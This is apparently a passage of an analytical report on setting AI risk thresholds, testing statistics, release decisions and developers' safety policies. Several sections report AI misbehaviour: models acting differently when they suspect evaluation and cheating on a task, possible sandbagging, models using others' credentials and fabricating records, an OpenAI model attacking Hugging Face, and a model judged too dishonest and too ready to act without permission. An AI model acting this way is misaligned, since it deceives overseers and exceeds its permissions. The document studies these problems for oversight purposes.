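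Working backwards from $1 billion to a test score is harder, because no score on this test would bring the total harm under that limit. By the paper's figures, even a model that never completed the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion in harm, nearly all of it through common crimes. The test bears on only about a quarter of the harm in the calculation, so it can't be used to control the rest.

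One could instead set a separate $1 billion limit for attacks on large companies. The permitted success rate would then be about 3.3%, or one completed attack in 30. However, the paper also estimates the success rate for these attacks by multiplying the chances of passing each stage, and gets 8.4% instead of 60%. If real attacks succeed only a seventh as often as simulated ones, the cutoff on the test rises from 3.3% to about 24%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, which is above the 3.3% cutoff but below the 24% one.

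For hacking, Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget. They chose this threshold because no model released before 2026 had reached it. Outsiders can check it without agreeing on the cost of cybercrime, since it doesn't depend on the dollar figures above, but it isn't derived from an acceptable level of harm.

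For biological weapons, the paper finds too little evidence to propose a threshold. Researchers can compare estimates about hacking with records of real break-ins, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. The available tests also focus on planning and laboratory knowledge and cover the physical stages of an attack poorly. This is a serious gap because an attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If attackers already succeed at planning 80% of the time, even perfect advice can raise their overall chance by only a quarter, but if they succeed at a physical stage 2% of the time, help with that stage could raise it up to fiftyfold.

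Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole process. Participants with Claude Opus 4 wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of participants without it. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The trials were small, and a protocol's score does not measure the chance that an attack would succeed.

Even a measured doubling of the chance of success would match a given harm limit at only one starting chance. In the hospital example, where the permitted rise is 0.1 percentage points, doubling a 0.2% chance adds twice that amount, while doubling a 0.02% chance adds only a fifth of it.

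### Deciding when the developer isn't sure

The derivation so far assumes that the developer can measure the model's danger. In practice, test results leave some probability, p, that the model is unsafe. A simple rule from decision theory sets how low p must be before release.

Let B be the benefit of releasing the model if it is safe, and L the loss if it is unsafe, compared with not releasing it. Release is worthwhile on average if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L. Rearranged, this means the developer should release only if:

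p < B / (B + L)

The limit is 50% if the loss would be as large as the benefit, and 0.1% if it would be 999 times as large.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of models like this one are unsafe. The developer has a test that 95% of safe models pass, but so do 10% of unsafe ones. Out of 100,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 safe models | 94,050 | 4,950 |
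| 1,000 unsafe models | 100 | 900 |

Of the 94,150 models that pass, 100 are unsafe (about 0.106%). A pass makes it nearly ten times less likely that the model is unsafe, but p is still just above the 0.1% limit. By this rule, the developer should hold the model back even though it passed.

The developer could raise the pass mark. Suppose only 80% of safe models and 4% of unsafe ones reach the higher mark. A pass then leaves p at about 0.05%, which is low enough, but the developer would hold back 19,800 safe models instead of 4,950. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss the same trade-off between letting dangerous models through and stopping safe ones. Under the rule, the minimum score is the lowest pass mark that brings p below B / (B + L).

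Small changes to the inputs can reverse the decision. If the developer had estimated that 0.9% of models were unsafe instead of 1%, p would have been about 0.096% after a pass on the original test, and the developer could have released the model. Few developers could justify choosing one of these estimates over the other.

B also depends on the alternative to releasing the model now. If a month's work would fix the problem, B is only the benefit of having the model a month sooner, so the limit on p is much lower than if the choice were between releasing it now and never. L depends on whose losses count. A catastrophe could harm the public far more than the developer, so a company that counts all its profits but only its own losses would accept a higher p than the public might.

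### Simpler ways to set the line

A developer can avoid most of these estimates by borrowing a threshold, such as the performance of human experts. This threshold is easy to explain and requires only a group of experts willing to take the test. But experts score about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, and Anterola and colleagues put GPT-4o, a model from 2024, at about 30%. GPT-5.5 scored about 52% in 2026.

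A threshold at expert level would therefore have been crossed in 2024, although a controlled study had by then found that AI gave no significant help in planning a biological attack. The test compares the model with an expert, but the danger depends on what a novice can do with the model's help. Anterola and colleagues treat expert-level scores on such tests as necessary but not sufficient for reaching their future biology threshold.

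Another option is to require that each model be at least as safe as the previous one. This takes little work, and an error in the test matters less if it affects both models equally. But this works only if the previous model was safe enough. And if the newer model's harmful answers are twice as useful to an attacker, the harm could double while the safety score stays the same.

The comparison can also drift. If the developer lets each new model score half a point lower than the last to account for chance variation, the refusal rate could fall by five points over ten releases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes a similar problem with capability tests that compare models with current tools instead of those of a fixed year.

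A third option is to copy the numerical limits of other industries. Murray and colleagues convert the US aviation limit, one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, into one per 114,155 years of flight by a single aircraft. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* cites the US limits for nuclear power, which are a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a large release of radioactive material.

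Each of these limits depends on a unit of use, and AI has no obvious equivalent. If the aviation limit applied to each conversation, a service that handled a billion conversations a day could have a catastrophe every day. Applying the nuclear limit to each model for each year would be more cautious, but the total risk would depend on the number of models. An AI-assisted pandemic could also kill far more people than a plane crash or a reactor accident, which would justify a lower limit on its probability. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues gave some support to using other industries' limits, but agreed slightly more strongly (0.82) that those limits may not fit AI.

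The institutions behind the numbers may be more useful to copy than the numbers themselves. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, government agencies commonly decide what risk is acceptable, companies must show that they meet the standard, and inspectors check. British nuclear regulators rely less on fixed numbers and expect operators to keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. An AI company that adopted only the number would still interpret it and judge its own compliance.

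For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues think that nobody can yet model the harm, because nothing like it has happened before. They instead propose a minimum of five times the past trend in progress, sustained for at least three months, which would fit the thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have. Three months at that rate would produce a year's worth of extra progress, as would a full year at twice the trend. They measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that Anthropic's models up to Mythos Preview had improved at about 2.7 times the trend. Companies might accept such a threshold easily, since it would require little more than they have already promised. But their agreement wouldn't show that progress just under five times the trend is safe.

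### Are the estimates good enough to bind anyone?

One objection to deriving thresholds from harm is that the estimates are too uncertain to decide a release. In the hacking example, changing one disputed success rate moved the cutoff from 3.3% to 24%. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts agreed that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a problem (1.23), and on average they were neutral on making a risk threshold a strict rule for release (0.00). They also worried that companies would play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44), which is easier when several inputs look defensible.

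Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that risk is harder to estimate reliably than capability. They propose that a company use its risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to release a model. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds could play a more direct part in that decision.

The experts surveyed were comfortable with letting risk thresholds inform release decisions (1.22) but less enthusiastic about using them to set capability thresholds (0.56). Respondents from the private sector were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others mildly agreed with it (0.70).

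## How sure must a developer be that a model is below the line?

Once a threshold exists, the developer still has to decide which side of it a new model is on. A test score can't settle this alone, because it uses one set of questions or attacks to estimate how the model would do with everything people might ask of it. Running more trials removes only part of the error, however many are run, so the developer also needs a rule for deciding under uncertainty.

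### What a clean test can show

Suppose testers make n independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and none succeeds. The safeguards' true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance that none of the n attempts succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

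By this rule, 100 clean attempts leave room for a failure rate of up to 3%. Showing that the rate is under 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean attempts, and more if any attempt succeeds:

| Failures seen | Attempts needed to show a rate under 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Raising that confidence to 99.9% takes about 6,900. Ruling out rarer failures takes far more attempts, about 300,000 for a limit of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence.

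The same reasoning applies to the invented refusal test from the first section, in which a model had to refuse at least 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. A model that answers ten of those requests still passes, but its true failure rate could be as high as 1.7%. A developer that wants 95% confidence in a refusal rate of at least 99% can allow at most four failures in the 1,000 requests, which is the number Model B had.

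The stricter pass mark also stops good models. A model that truly fails 0.5% of the time would fail more than four requests in over half of such tests. With 5,000 requests, the developer could allow 38 failures at the same level of confidence, and this model would pass about 99% of the time. A larger test reduces both kinds of error, whereas moving the pass mark reduces one and increases the other.

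Large tests are practical for short requests but not for long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, and the model succeeded three times, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

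GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs of the simulated corporate attack, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 56%. That range includes both cutoffs from the previous section, 3.3% and 24%, so ten runs are too few to show whether the model was over either. Ten runs can also be too few for Anterola and colleagues' simpler rule, which depends only on whether a model can complete the attack at all. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten runs in about 35% of such tests.

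Even a few runs can be decisive if the results are lopsided. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test, in all 12 attempts. With 95% confidence, its true success rate on that test is above about 78%. Twelve runs are enough to show that a model usually succeeds, but showing that it almost never does would take many more.

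### Related questions and missed failures

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose a developer's 3,000 requests consist of 100 scenarios, each worded in 30 ways. If a model refuses one wording, it will probably refuse the other 29 too, so they add little information. A standard correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per scenario and ρ measures how similar the results are within a scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

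If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 requests are equivalent to only about 194 independent ones, and a test with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5% instead of 0.1%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 100, and the failure rate could be up to 3%.

Varying the wording of prompts is still useful because it shows whether a result depends on the exact phrasing. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeated runs with varied prompts for that reason. But a developer that wants to rule out rare failures needs more scenarios. Even then, the calculation covers only the kinds of attack in the test, while attackers look for kinds that testers missed and share what works.

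Finding no failures is also weaker evidence if the grader can miss some. Developers often use an AI model to grade thousands of transcripts. If it catches only half of the failures, 3,000 attempts with no detected failure show that the failure rate is under 1 in 500, rather than under 1 in 1,000. When AISI used an automated monitor to count attempts at cheating, it checked the monitor against examples that people had found by hand and described its counts as lower bounds.

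### Testing until something passes

Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, and a developer retrains and retests the model each time it fails. If the retraining never makes the model safer, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The developer couldn't tell from the pass alone whether the retraining had worked.

To keep the overall chance of passing an unsafe version at 10% over five attempts, each test would have to let through only about 2% of unsafe versions. The developer can also keep a fresh set of requests for the final version, because people tend to fix the failures they have just seen, and the model may then pass the old test without becoming safer in general. Readers of a system card need to know how many versions the developer tested, as well as the score of the one it released.

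Running many tests on one model creates the opposite problem, a higher chance of a false alarm. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. A developer therefore has good reason to investigate a single bad result before acting on it, but the same reasoning makes it easy to dismiss a bad result that was correct.

### Errors that more trials don't remove

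Running a test more times makes its result more precise but does not correct flaws in the test, such as weak elicitation. Testing conditions can also change the result substantially. In AISI's tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to succeed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

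The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI said its results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a real company. The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services sooner than intended. The score may therefore understate what the models can do with more help and overstate how well they would do against a defended network, and repeating the test would not correct either error.

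Leaked test questions can also bias a result in either direction. A model trained on the answers to a hacking test will look more dangerous than it is, which is why OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench for Astra. A model trained on the requests in a refusal test will look safer than it is. A developer that searches its training data for copies of the test may still miss paraphrases.

Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer distinguish dangerous models from merely capable ones. Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, using a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed to have become too easy.

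Those are fair objections to the test. But when Claude Opus 5 took an updated influence-campaign test, Anthropic reported without similar doubts that the model was "well below the capability needed". A low score on an easy test is stronger evidence than a high one. But if a developer accepts low scores and sets aside high ones, the test can only clear models, never trigger a threshold. The developer needs a harder test ready for models that score high.

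### Models that suspect a test

Tests of behaviour can also give misleading results, because a model may act differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

Suppose a developer ran 3,000 clean trials and the model raised the possibility of being tested at that rate. Only 120 of the trials would be ones where it hadn't, and 120 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.5%. The other 2,880 are good evidence about real use only if suspicion doesn't change what the model does. A model can consider the possibility without necessarily being convinced of it or acting on it.

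Evidence on that point is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones.

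The models' guesses about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. Models that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially up or down. The tests matched real situations only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

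A result for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a behaviour benchmark. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the older Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative.

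These two results suggest that suspicion of being tested can distort a model's score by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model and the test, so a developer can't correct every score in the same way. Anthropic's investigation found that awareness of being tested affected a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little idea of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

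Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model could deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous ability, and its score would be too low however often the developer repeated the test.

More realistic tests help for a while. Infobae reports that OpenAI has found that one generation of models may detect an artificial setting that the previous generation treated as real. The company therefore also monitors models during training and real use, and gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Those agents found models that used credentials belonging to others and fabricated records. Public use provides the best evidence about behaviour outside a test, but only after the release decision.

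### Who has to prove what

Even after testing, a developer may not know whether a model has crossed a threshold. The developer can wait to act until the evidence shows that the model has crossed it, or act whenever the evidence can't rule that out.

Whether Mythos 5.2 counts as below Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on how sure the company must be. The threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic's best estimate was 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic refitted the calculation 100 times and got a result of 2 or more 32 times.

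| Rule for acting | What it asks | Result for Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a crossing | Is the whole interval at or above 2? | No: it starts at 1.62 |
| A crossing is more likely than not | Is the best estimate at or above 2? | No: it is 1.88 |
| The evidence can't rule out a crossing | Does the interval reach 2? | Yes: it ends at 2.28 |

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic had to treat the model as having reached the threshold because the company couldn't rule that out. Anthropic's policy doesn't quite require this, since its test is whether the company observes or expects a doubling. But a one-in-three result is hard to dismiss as remote.

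The choice of rule also affects whether a developer has a reason to test well. Smaller and sloppier tests give wider intervals. If a developer has to act only when a crossing is proven, a wide interval lets it carry on, so it gains nothing by testing better. If it has to act unless it can rule out a crossing, a wide interval brings extra duties, which it can avoid by testing better.

Kasirzadeh (2024) argued in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that developers should bear this burden at the higher levels of danger. She was especially concerned about false negatives, dangerous models that a developer places at too low a level, and suggested making developers financially responsible for the accuracy of their classifications. Developers decided several releases in 2025 and 2026 under the "cannot rule out" standard.

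Nobody can rule out anything completely, so the "cannot rule out" standard, taken literally, would apply to every model, including harmless ones. It needs a stated level of confidence, such as 95% or 99.9%, and a list of the evidence that would reach it. The Frontier Model Forum admits that for biology it is still unclear which combination of evidence would be enough. It recommends using several kinds, since a single evaluation is unlikely to settle the matter. Several tests add less evidence if they share a flaw, such as weak elicitation. Until the required evidence is specified, a developer can loosen "cannot rule out" by deciding that its doubts are small enough.

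### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic first ran into this problem on a large scale in biology. When it wrote its 2023 policy, the company hoped that a model crossing the line would bring in stricter safeguards and give it public evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that this part of the plan had largely failed because its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". The models showed enough knowledge of biology to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence of high risk either.

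Anthropic looked for better evidence, including by supporting an extensive wet-lab trial, a study involving physical laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Even a clear result would have described an older model. A reassuring result would not have shown that a stronger successor was safe, although a finding of serious danger would probably apply to the successor too.

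Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, starting in May 2025. Its doubt was reason enough to protect its own models, but "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument for asking rivals and governments to accept burdensome limits.

Anthropic also says that these safeguards came at a reasonable cost, but that those it had sketched for higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place. It cites a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". If doubt alone had been enough to require those higher safeguards, Anthropic might have had to stop. The company instead rewrote the policy, citing the ambiguity, the political climate and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements alone.

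That history gives some support to both sides. Anthropic acted without proof, as the "cannot rule out" standard requires. But it changed its commitments before the standard became burdensome, so the episode doesn't show that a company would follow the standard when doing so is a heavy burden.

It is now becoming similarly unclear whether models are below Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In the Mythos 5.2 tests, participants worked on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas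 were new.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what higher number would have changed the company's mind. He worries that this method will miss the point at which a series of modest improvements becomes dangerous. Any result can count as ambiguous unless Anthropic names that number in advance. Naming it would at least let the company narrow the ambiguity with further tests.

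### Safety margins and false alarms

A developer can allow for these errors by setting an alert threshold below the capability threshold. The gap between the two is a safety margin.

The margin has to cover more than chance. Take the invented virology test from the first section, with 200 questions and a capability threshold of 60%. The developer might work out the margin like this:

- 6 points for chance, since a model whose true level is 60% would score 54% or lower about one time in twenty;
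- 4 points for better elicitation, if users are likely to get more out of the model than the testers did;
- 5 points for progress, if the developer will keep improving the model before it tests again.

That puts the alert threshold at 45%. Model A, which scored 40%, would be below it, while a model that scored 50% would get closer testing. The allowance for chance comes from a formula, but the other allowances are forecasts, which the developer can check later against what users achieved and how much the model improved.

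Anthropic's first policy already had a buffer of this kind, and called for new tests with each fourfold increase in the computing power the company used. Kasirzadeh wanted a larger buffer and a staged release that starts in a tightly controlled setting and widens only after further evidence of safety. Staging helps with errors that testing can't remove, because the developer learns from real use while few people have access.

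A wider margin produces more false alarms. In the virology example, a model whose true level is 42% would reach the 45% alert threshold by chance about one time in five. The developer can accept that if the only consequence is two more weeks of testing, but it will want stronger evidence before cancelling a release. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence for further testing than for disruptive steps, as long as the developer prepares for those steps while it waits.

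Precaution also makes models less useful to ordinary users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the filters for biology, hacking and AI development to avoid missing dangerous requests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that they flagged about 5% of normal queries, and says that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. He still thinks the filters were worthwhile, because without them Anthropic would have offered everyone only the weaker model.

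Margins work best when ability grows gradually. On Zero Energy, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. According to Engadget, AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test. An alert threshold at, say, a 20% success rate would have given no warning, because neither model scored between 0% and 100%. Counting how many stages of the attack each model completed might have shown the danger earlier, while every full attempt was still failing.

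## Why can the same score permit one release and forbid another?

A test score measures a model, but the harm from releasing it also depends on who can use it, which tools it has, what safeguards surround it and whether the developer can withdraw it. A company takes a much smaller risk by giving a few hospital security teams a model that can hack than by putting its weights online for anyone to download.

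### One model, three releases

In the earlier hospital example, criminals make 100 attempts a year and each success does $50 million of damage. Suppose a new model raises their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points if they get its full help. Each attempt with that help then adds $50,000 of expected harm. To compare releases, the earlier formula needs one more term, for how often attackers get past the safeguards:

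added yearly harm = attempts × share getting past safeguards × rise in success probability × damage per success

Here "attempts" means only attempts by people with access to the model. Suppose vetting customers cuts the number of attempts from 100 to one, and the safeguards on the developer's own servers have a 90% chance of stopping that one. People who download the weights face no comparable barrier, because they can retrain the model not to refuse and run it without monitoring.

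| Release | Attempts with access | Share getting past safeguards | Added harm per year | One extra successful attack every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers | 1 | 10% | $5,000 | 10,000 years |
| The public | 100 | 10% | $500,000 | 100 years |
| Open weights | 100 | 100% | $5 million | 10 years |

If the developer tolerates at most $1 million of added harm a year, rather than the $5 million used earlier, it can offer the model to the public but can't publish the weights.

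The same limit also gives a different capability threshold for each type of release. To stay within the limit, the model could raise attackers' success rate by at most 20 percentage points if only vetted customers had it, 0.2 points in a public release, and 0.02 points with open weights. A cutoff set for public release would be ten times too high for open weights and needlessly strict for vetted customers.

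Anterola and colleagues made a similar comparison for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first offered only to selected organisations. Their $67.9 billion estimate of added cybercrime assumed ordinary public access. They then adjusted it for other kinds of release:

| Release | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
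| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion |

The paper assumes these adjustments rather than measuring them. For example, it assumes that open weights would double the harm of public access. The paper is more useful for the question it gives auditors. They could ask whether a company's restrictions cut attackers' use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access, which is roughly the cut needed to bring the harm below $1 billion.

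Vetting also works better against unskilled attackers than against sophisticated ones. Anterola and colleagues assumed that trusted access would leave only 0.1% of the harm that the least skilled criminals would cause with public access, but 9% for the most capable state-backed groups, who can pose as legitimate customers. Restricting access therefore removes a larger share of the risk when a model crosses a threshold about novices than when it crosses one about governments.

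### Tools, reversibility and lost benefits

Suppose a model goes beyond its instructions in one task out of 1,000. If it can only draft text for someone to check, that person may catch the problem. If it can send email and change a company's live systems, the same failure rate could lead to data being leaked or deleted before anyone checks.

OpenAI accepts limits on a model's tools as a safeguard. Its staff can argue that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm because it lacks the necessary permissions. That argument fails if the company later grants those permissions, so OpenAI's framework also covers significant changes to a model already in use. Examples include publishing its weights, adding major features or letting customers train it further on their own data (fine-tuning).

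How a model will be released can also change its score. If OpenAI intends to publish a model's weights, its testers may need to fine-tune the model as an attacker could before they test it. The model may then score higher on dangerous abilities than it would in tests for a release on OpenAI's own servers. A 99.6% refusal rate offers little assurance once the weights are public, because anyone can retrain the model.

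Behaviour scores don't transfer automatically either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's tests as proxies, because it can't put a model in every situation the model might meet. Researchers are still studying how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations.

Safeguards can differ between users of the same model. In October 2024 Anthropic began to accept access controls and monitoring in place of intensive red-teaming for versions limited to staff, testers and sufficiently trusted customers. Versions open to everyone still had to pass the red-teaming. Anthropic still exempts some trusted users from its filters. In the hospital example, removing the safeguards for vetted customers would raise the added harm from $5,000 to $50,000 a year, a tenth of the figure for public release. The extra harm may be worth accepting if the customers are security teams whose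 work the filters would block.

Being able to reverse a release matters most when the developer's estimate is wrong. If the model actually raises attackers' success by a full percentage point, ten times the estimate, public release adds $5 million of harm a year, but a developer that notices and withdraws the model after three months limits the total to $1.25 million. Open weights would add $50 million a year for as long as attackers found the model useful, because the developer couldn't recall the copies. Withdrawing the hosted model isn't a complete remedy, since someone may already have used its answers to train another model without the same safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes this risk.

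Restrictions also keep the model from people who would use it well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model is worth $2 million a year to users if only vetted customers have it, $10 million if the public does and $12 million with open weights. All three releases do more good than harm. But moving from public access to open weights adds $2 million of benefit and $4.5 million of harm, so the developer should stop at public access. The developer therefore needs to compare each release with the more restricted ones, as well as with no release.

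Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. But comparing total benefits with total risks can obscure who gains and who loses. In this example, the hospitals bear the harm whether or not they use the model.

### Why OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage

Limiting who can use a model reduces some risks but not others. Keeping it inside the company is almost the safest choice for preventing misuse by criminals. But a misaligned model may be most dangerous there, since it could interfere with the training of later models.

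In November 2026 OpenAI described how it changes its protections as a model moves through three stages:

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no live internet access. The company is least sure of the model's behaviour at this stage, so it depends mainly on restricting what the model can reach and on monitoring it. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, to test whether the barriers hold.
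2. **Internal use.** Employees use the model for practical work. They can connect it to the wider internet, the workplace chat service Slack, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. A fully sealed model couldn't do this work, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour, controls built into the surrounding systems and live monitoring. It looks especially for attempts to get around restrictions or send sensitive data to the wrong place.
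3. **External release.** Customers use the model for their own purposes, sometimes on their own computers. OpenAI has less control over what they connect it to, so the model's behaviour and the system-level controls matter even more. It also has to deal with customers who want to do harm.

No single protection is enough at any stage. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors every internal use of a model with tools. In September another model, still in training, got limited internet access through a misconfigured network service. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within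 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The same test results can therefore be acceptable at one stage and not at the next. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra too dishonest, and too ready to act without permission, to sell to customers. But it still hoped to train future models from the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. Those faults matter less in a sealed environment, where the developer can try to correct them, than on a customer's computer.

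### What if a rival's model is already available?

The calculations so far compare each release with a world where attackers have no similar help. A developer can instead count only the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what rivals' models already make possible.

If a rival has already published the weights of an equally capable model, the hospital attackers' chance of success has already risen from 0.2% to 0.3%. A second such model would not raise it further, so even publishing the second model's weights would have a marginal risk of zero. Attacks would still cost hospitals $5 million a year more than before either model existed.

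The argument is much weaker if the rival's model has good safeguards. Suppose attackers get past each company's safeguards 10% of the time, and success against one doesn't affect their chance against the other. With access to both models, they would get help 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). The second public release would add $450,000 of harm a year, almost as much as the first. The added harm would be lower if the same tricks worked on both models.

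The marginal risk argument is also weak for misaligned models, because each one adds to the total risk. If two companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. A second capable model may add less to the risk of misuse, since an attacker may need only one.

### What the policies allow

OpenAI takes rivals into account in two ways. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A separate clause, in the April 2025 framework, lets OpenAI change its requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, and can then adjust its own safeguards only if it:

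- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- stays more protective than the other developer, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition keeps OpenAI's minimum above a rival's. But OpenAI's minimum then depends on the rival's, so a very careless competitor could justify a large reduction. The first condition may not prevent this, because the rival's release has already raised the overall risk and a further increase may look small by comparison.

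Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk. Gary Marcus, a longtime OpenAI critic, told them that the clause was a sign of a race to the bottom and that competitive pressure drove the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI, said that such a race was already speeding up.

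Anthropic has no clause that simply lets it lower its safeguards to match a rival's. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, and the 2026 version dropped that promise. If Anthropic now finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must publish:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
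- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or making more advanced ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

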